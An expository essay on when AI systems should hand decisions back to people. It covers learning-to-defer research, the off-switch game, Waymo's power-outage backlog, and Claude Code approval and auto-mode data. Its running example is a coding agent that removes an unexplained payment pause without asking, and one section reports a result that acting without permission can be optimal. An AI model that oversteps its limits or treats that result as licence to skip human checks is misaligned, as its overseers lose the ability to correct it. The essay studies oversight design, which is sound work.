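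An agent loses the advantage of having an old version when someone wants the program to do something new. It can translate the payment code without knowing what the pause is for, but it needs to know that if it has to make payments faster. A successful rewrite is therefore limited evidence that agents can decide what to change.

### Code that nobody understands

A team that sets its agents to pause and ask needs somebody who knows the answer, and such people may become less common as agents write more of the code. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and are now 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have started to give up reading them. Developers accept code that works and put off understanding it, which the researchers call "comprehension debt".

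A person who writes an odd line of code usually knows why, at least for a while, but if an agent wrote it and nobody read it closely, there may be no colleague to ask. Some teams respond by handing maintenance back to the agents and relying on tests to catch mistakes. Only 53.9 percent of those surveyed rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the practices. One interviewee suggested keeping the specifications, tests and constraints instead, and regenerating the code when it needs to change.

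That approach makes the written record more important, since nothing else would carry over from one version to the next. An agent can help by noting why it made each change, which facts it was given, and which it assumed. For example, it could record that it removed a pause because it found no use for it. A developer who remembers the phone call with the bank could then restore the pause, if they read the note before the bank starts blocking payments.

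## When an AI should hand a decision back

In the payment example, the agent removes the pause and the developer finds out only afterward. Asking first would have been less trouble. But an agent that asked about every odd line of code wouldn't save any time, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named the problem "learning to defer". Their model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a person, who may have information that the model lacks. Earlier researchers had also built models that could pass, but they applied the same fixed penalty to every pass, as if the person were equally good at every kind of case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model's uncertain answer is better than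 the doctor's.

The model should therefore compare two expected losses. It should defer when

E[ loss if the person decides | X ] + c < E[ loss if the system decides | X ]

Here c is the burden of asking, including the person's time and any delay. Both expectations are averages over cases with the same X, the data the system has. If the person has private information U and uses it well, the left-hand side is smaller. Records of the person's past decisions and their outcomes are enough, so the developer doesn't need to know what U is.

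Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a practical way to train a model to defer to a person, by adding "defer" to the list of answers it can give. If the person got a training case right, the training rewards both the correct answer and "defer". Otherwise, it rewards only the correct answer. They proved that the ideal solution to this training problem is also the best deferral rule. In one test, on small photographs of ten kinds of object, simulated annotators based on real people's labels were right 95.2 percent of the time. Adding the model, which labelled about half of the photographs itself, raised this to 96.3 percent. The model and the annotators saw the same photographs, so the gain came from their different strengths and not from private information.

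A made-up shop shows how the rule works when the person does have private information. A wrong order costs the shop 100, and asking the manager costs 5.

| Kind of order | System wrong | Manager wrong | Expected loss, system | Expected loss, manager, plus cost of asking | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday | 8% | 6% | 8 | 11 | System |
| Summer Saturday | 20% | 5% | 20 | 10 | Manager |
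| New product | 30% | 28% | 30 | 33 | System |

The manager is more accurate in every row, but asking is worthwhile only on summer Saturdays, when street events are common and the manager usually knows about them.

### Why low confidence is a poor guide

A simpler rule is for the system to ask the manager whenever it is unsure. With a cut-off of a 25 percent chance of error, it would ask about new products, where the manager knows little more than the system does, but decide alone on Saturdays, where the manager knows a lot. Over 100 orders of each kind, the shop would lose 6,100, compared with 5,800 if the system never asked and 4,800 if it compared the two expected losses. With a 15 percent cut-off, the system would ask in both cases and the shop would lose 5,100.

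This example favors the simple rule because it assumes that the system's estimate of its own error rate is accurate. A system can also be very confident because its data contain no sign of what is missing. The coding agent that removed the pause, for example, had good reason to report high confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag describe cases that no model could classify correctly from its input X, even with unlimited data, but that an expert can classify using side information. They call finding these cases "the hard task". A model can learn to find them if they share features in X, as summer Saturdays do, and if it has enough records of the expert getting them right.

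### The case that looks like all the others

One Tuesday, a burst water main closes the street outside the shop. The manager walked past it that morning, but the system's data look the same as on any other Tuesday, so it compares 8 with 11 and places the usual order. That order is wrong for this Tuesday, even though the policy behind it is right for Tuesdays in general. More training data would improve the estimates of the 8 and the 11 but would not show that this Tuesday is different. The swap test on emergency doctors' decisions has the same limit.

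Only the manager can tell that this Tuesday is different, so the manager needs to know what the system is about to do while there is still time to change it, and needs permission to step in. The system could notify the manager that it will place the usual order at four o'clock unless the manager changes it. A notice takes less of the manager's time than a question because it doesn't need a reply.

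Suppose the time it takes to read the notice is worth 0.5, and on one weekday in 100 the manager knows something that would correct a wrong order and save 100. A manager who reads carefully and catches 80 percent of these cases saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 a day, which is more than the reading time is worth. A manager who skims and catches only 40 percent saves 0.4, which is less. False alarms reduce the saving further. Notices are therefore most useful when short and limited to decisions that a local fact could plausibly change. The manager's silence also doesn't show whether the order is fine or the notice went unread.

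### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Handing the whole decision back to a person can waste what the system knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a patient has one of four conditions. The system knows one fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor knows another from talking to the patient. Either fact narrows the four conditions to two, so the system and the doctor are each right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. If the doctor tells the system the missing fact, the system can identify the condition every time.

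Pugnana and colleagues therefore train two models, one that uses X alone and one that also uses the expert's input. If the expert can help with at most 10 percent of cases, the system should request input on the 10 percent where it predicts the input will reduce its loss most. In their experiments, this did better than ordinary deferral when experts gave more than just an answer. The system still has to choose those cases using X alone, so it would not request input on the Tuesday with the burst water main.

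The shop's system could apply this approach by asking the manager whether anything unusual is happening in the street on Saturday, instead of asking how much to order. The manager knows about the fair but may be worse than the system at working out how much stock to order for it. This works when the manager can put the local knowledge into words. If the knowledge is tacit, the manager may be able to give only a judgment, such as a guess at Saturday's sales, rather than a fact.

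A judgment can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, consider an expert whose errors are predictable, such as a weather model that always forecasts too high. Suppose the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 4, and asking the expert adds a fee of 2. The expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with an error variance of 1, so their average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. If the system uses them unchanged, the total is 12. If it subtracts 3 degrees from each one, the error falls to 1 and the total to 3, which is less than the 4 from not asking.

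The system has to learn that correction from the answers it buys. Early on, its corrections are poor, so the expert looks less useful than they are. If the system then stops asking, it never gets the data to improve. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm allows for this by estimating how much of the loss could come from corrections it is still learning. On four sets of test data, it had a lower total loss, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. However, it assumes that the system learns the true outcome every time, which is realistic for weather but not for a shop that records only sales or for a bail court.

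The expert may also need information from the system. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers systems that choose both which expert to ask and what extra information to provide, with a fee for each. The choice of information matters because the same material doesn't help everyone. Radiologists, for example, benefited more reliably from the patient's history than from an AI's predictions. Learning the best pairings takes a lot of data because full training requires every expert's results with every source of information.

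### When a reply is worth waiting for

AI safety researchers have studied a similar choice in a model called the off-switch game. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure how good the action would be. Write W for what the action is worth to the person and p(W) for the chance that the person allows it. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's gain from waiting is

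E[ p(W) × W ] − max( E[W], 0 )

Suppose the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. The table shows how the value of waiting depends on the person.

| How the person responds | Average result of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 7 | 6 |
| Correctly 80% of the time | 4.4 | 3.4 |
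| By tossing a coin | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| By always saying yes | 1 | 0 |

Waiting helps only if the person's reply gives information about whether the action is good. In this example, the person has to be right more than about 54 percent of the time, and more often still if waiting has a downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting at once. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Deferring to the toddler would be a mistake, because the toddler might press an off switch, but this would not indicate whether the car was driving safely.

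Their game is mainly about a robot that is unsure what the person wants. But they note that even a robot that knew exactly what the person wanted could choose something disastrous if it "lacks some key datum" that the person has. In the original game, the person also knows everything the robot knows, which is rarely true of someone supervising an AI agent.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a person and an AI each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

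| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks whether to run the code and tells the person nothing else, the person's best response is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which earns an average of 1. The pair earns more, an average of 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So the best policy can involve acting without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the AI.

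This happens because the question leaves out what the AI knows. If the AI also said which system the code was for, the person could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss. But giving the person only somewhat more information sometimes makes it best for the AI to ask less. An agent that asks for approval should explain what it found and what it is assuming, as well as what it wants to do.

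### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. The driverless taxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally ask for confirmation that it is making the safest choice, and according to Autonomous Vehicle International, that confirmation comes from a person.

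On the day of the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. So many cars sent requests for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. As the outage continued and officials asked people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

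Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and it reports that they worked well in smaller power cuts. Its account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a queue can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 3. If a power cut raises that to 15, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

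The cost of asking, c, therefore depends on how many other systems are asking at the same moment. A car that assumes a delay of a few seconds, as on a normal day, will ask far too often during a power cut. It also fails to count the delay to everyone stuck behind it. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped Waymo taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a certain order. That is hard if the remote assistance system treats each car separately.

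More staff would have shortened the queue, but most of them would have had little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to give every car information about power cuts in its area, so that it could cross dark junctions more decisively. This adds to X a fact that each car previously had to request from staff. The approach suited this problem because all the cars were missing much the same fact, and one message could supply it to the whole fleet. It will not help with the next unfamiliar event, which may produce another wave of requests before anyone has written an update.

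Coding agents could cause the same problem. If a company runs hundreds of agents and someone changes a piece of code they all rely on, the agents may all stop to ask the same engineer about it. The company could reduce the engineer's load by grouping identical questions and sending each answer to every agent that needs it. Each agent also needs something safe to do if no answer comes. A car that stops in a junction blocks traffic, but a coding agent can usually leave the code as it is and work on something else.

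### How Anthropic's agents are meant to ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats both asking too little and asking too much as mistakes. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". But the document also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so Claude can't assume that stopping to ask has no downside.

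Some of the constitution's guidance concerns local knowledge that Claude doesn't have. A business that uses Claude may give it an odd instruction without explaining why. For example, an airline might tell it not to discuss the weather even if a customer asks, perhaps because customers would take the answer as advice on delays. Like a new employee, Claude should generally follow such an instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but it should be less trusting when the instruction could do more harm. The same principle would favour keeping the two-second pause in the payment code until someone had explained it, although the constitution discusses instructions from people, not unexplained lines of code.

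These rules help only when Claude can tell that a request is ambiguous or an instruction is odd. Anthropic also cautions that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how often its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which reproduces the main findings, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic puts the rates at 16.4 percent of turns for the agent's questions and 7.1 percent for people's interruptions. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that the agent also asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones.

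A high rate of questions doesn't show that the agent asks the right ones, and the reasons Darwin AI reports are better evidence. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and in 13 percent it was clarifying a vague request. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context (32 percent of interruptions). In those cases, the person knew something relevant and the agent had carried on without asking for it. A deferral rule based on X is likely to miss this kind of gap, although some of that context may have been in files the agent could have read. The data also can't include cases where the person knew something relevant but wasn't watching.

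### Approvals that carry little information

Many agents ask for permission as well as for information. Claude Code originally asked before running any command or changing any file, unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a person approves everything, waiting for their approval gains nothing, as the last row of the off-switch table shows.

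To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, who may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Still, the fall is what one would expect if frequent requests wear out people's attention.

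Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections may be part of refining a plan. But developers can also apply their local knowledge more easily to a plan, because it lets them see whether the agent has misunderstood the project. A single command to edit a file gives them much less to judge. Asking once about the plan may therefore be more useful than asking many times about individual steps.

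In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People should therefore get fewer questions, and the ones they get should matter more. But the check also works from what it can observe, so it would probably let the agent delete the two-second pause, which looks like a routine edit.

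### Widening autonomy as corrections fall

An organisation can base how much an agent may do alone on the agent's record, rather than fixing it in advance. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes doing this separately for each skill. The agent first only observes. It then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

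An agent can move up a level only if the share of its outputs that people had to correct is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. A person must authorise the change, and the agent must also pass an automatic quality score if one is available. It moves down automatically if corrections rise too far or it meets unfamiliar cases. This asymmetry is sensible because a mistaken promotion can do harm that a mistaken demotion doesn't.

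The weakness is that the correction rate measures the reviewer as well as the agent. Ignoring unnecessary corrections,

correction rate = error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

If the agent makes errors in 10 percent of its outputs and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them, the correction rate is 8 percent. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only 20 percent, the rate falls to 2 percent. The agent has not improved, but the lower rate makes it seem ready for promotion, which would remove the little checking that remains.

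Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem and recommend occasionally planting known errors. If the reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the organisation can estimate that they catch about 20 percent of all errors. Dividing the 2 percent correction rate by 0.2 then gives an estimated true error rate of 10 percent. This method works well for errors that resemble the planted ones, but less well for errors that depend on local knowledge, because whoever plants them has to know the local fact, and the reviewer may be the only one who does.

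Small samples also make an agent's error rate hard to judge. Even if the reviewer catches every error, 50 outputs without a correction are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent takes about 150 clean outputs in a row. A good record also reflects the conditions at the time. If an agent ordered well during a year when the street never closed, its record doesn't show how well it would order during a closure.

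Weber and Taneja work for a company that is developing such a system. Their small pilot, scored by a language model, tested the quality of the system's output, not whether the promotion rules lead to safe decisions. Data from Anthropic's own staff fit the idea that people can step back as agents improve. The summary on jc-aiwiki reports that Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The higher success rate makes this persuasive, because the fall in interventions could also have come from people paying less attention.

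Experienced users in Anthropic's wider data approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Like the notice to the shop manager, this depends on the person watching and knowing what to look for.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system should also reduce its autonomy when it finds a gap in its knowledge, and ask for the specific input it needs. In the paper's example, a system that inspects the paint on car parts encounters an unfamiliar part. It keeps inspecting, but a person checks its decisions. The proposal suits this case because the system can detect that the part is new and mistakes are easy to correct. But a system would not reduce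 its autonomy in response to a burst water main that does not appear in its data.

They also propose that systems occasionally return tasks they could do alone, so that people keep the skills they need in an emergency. If the system chooses those tasks at random, it also gets data it would otherwise lose. Once the shop's system handles every weekday order, nobody can tell whether the manager would still be wrong 6 percent of the time or has since learned something that would make asking worthwhile. The shop could gradually find out by returning two of every hundred weekday orders to the manager.
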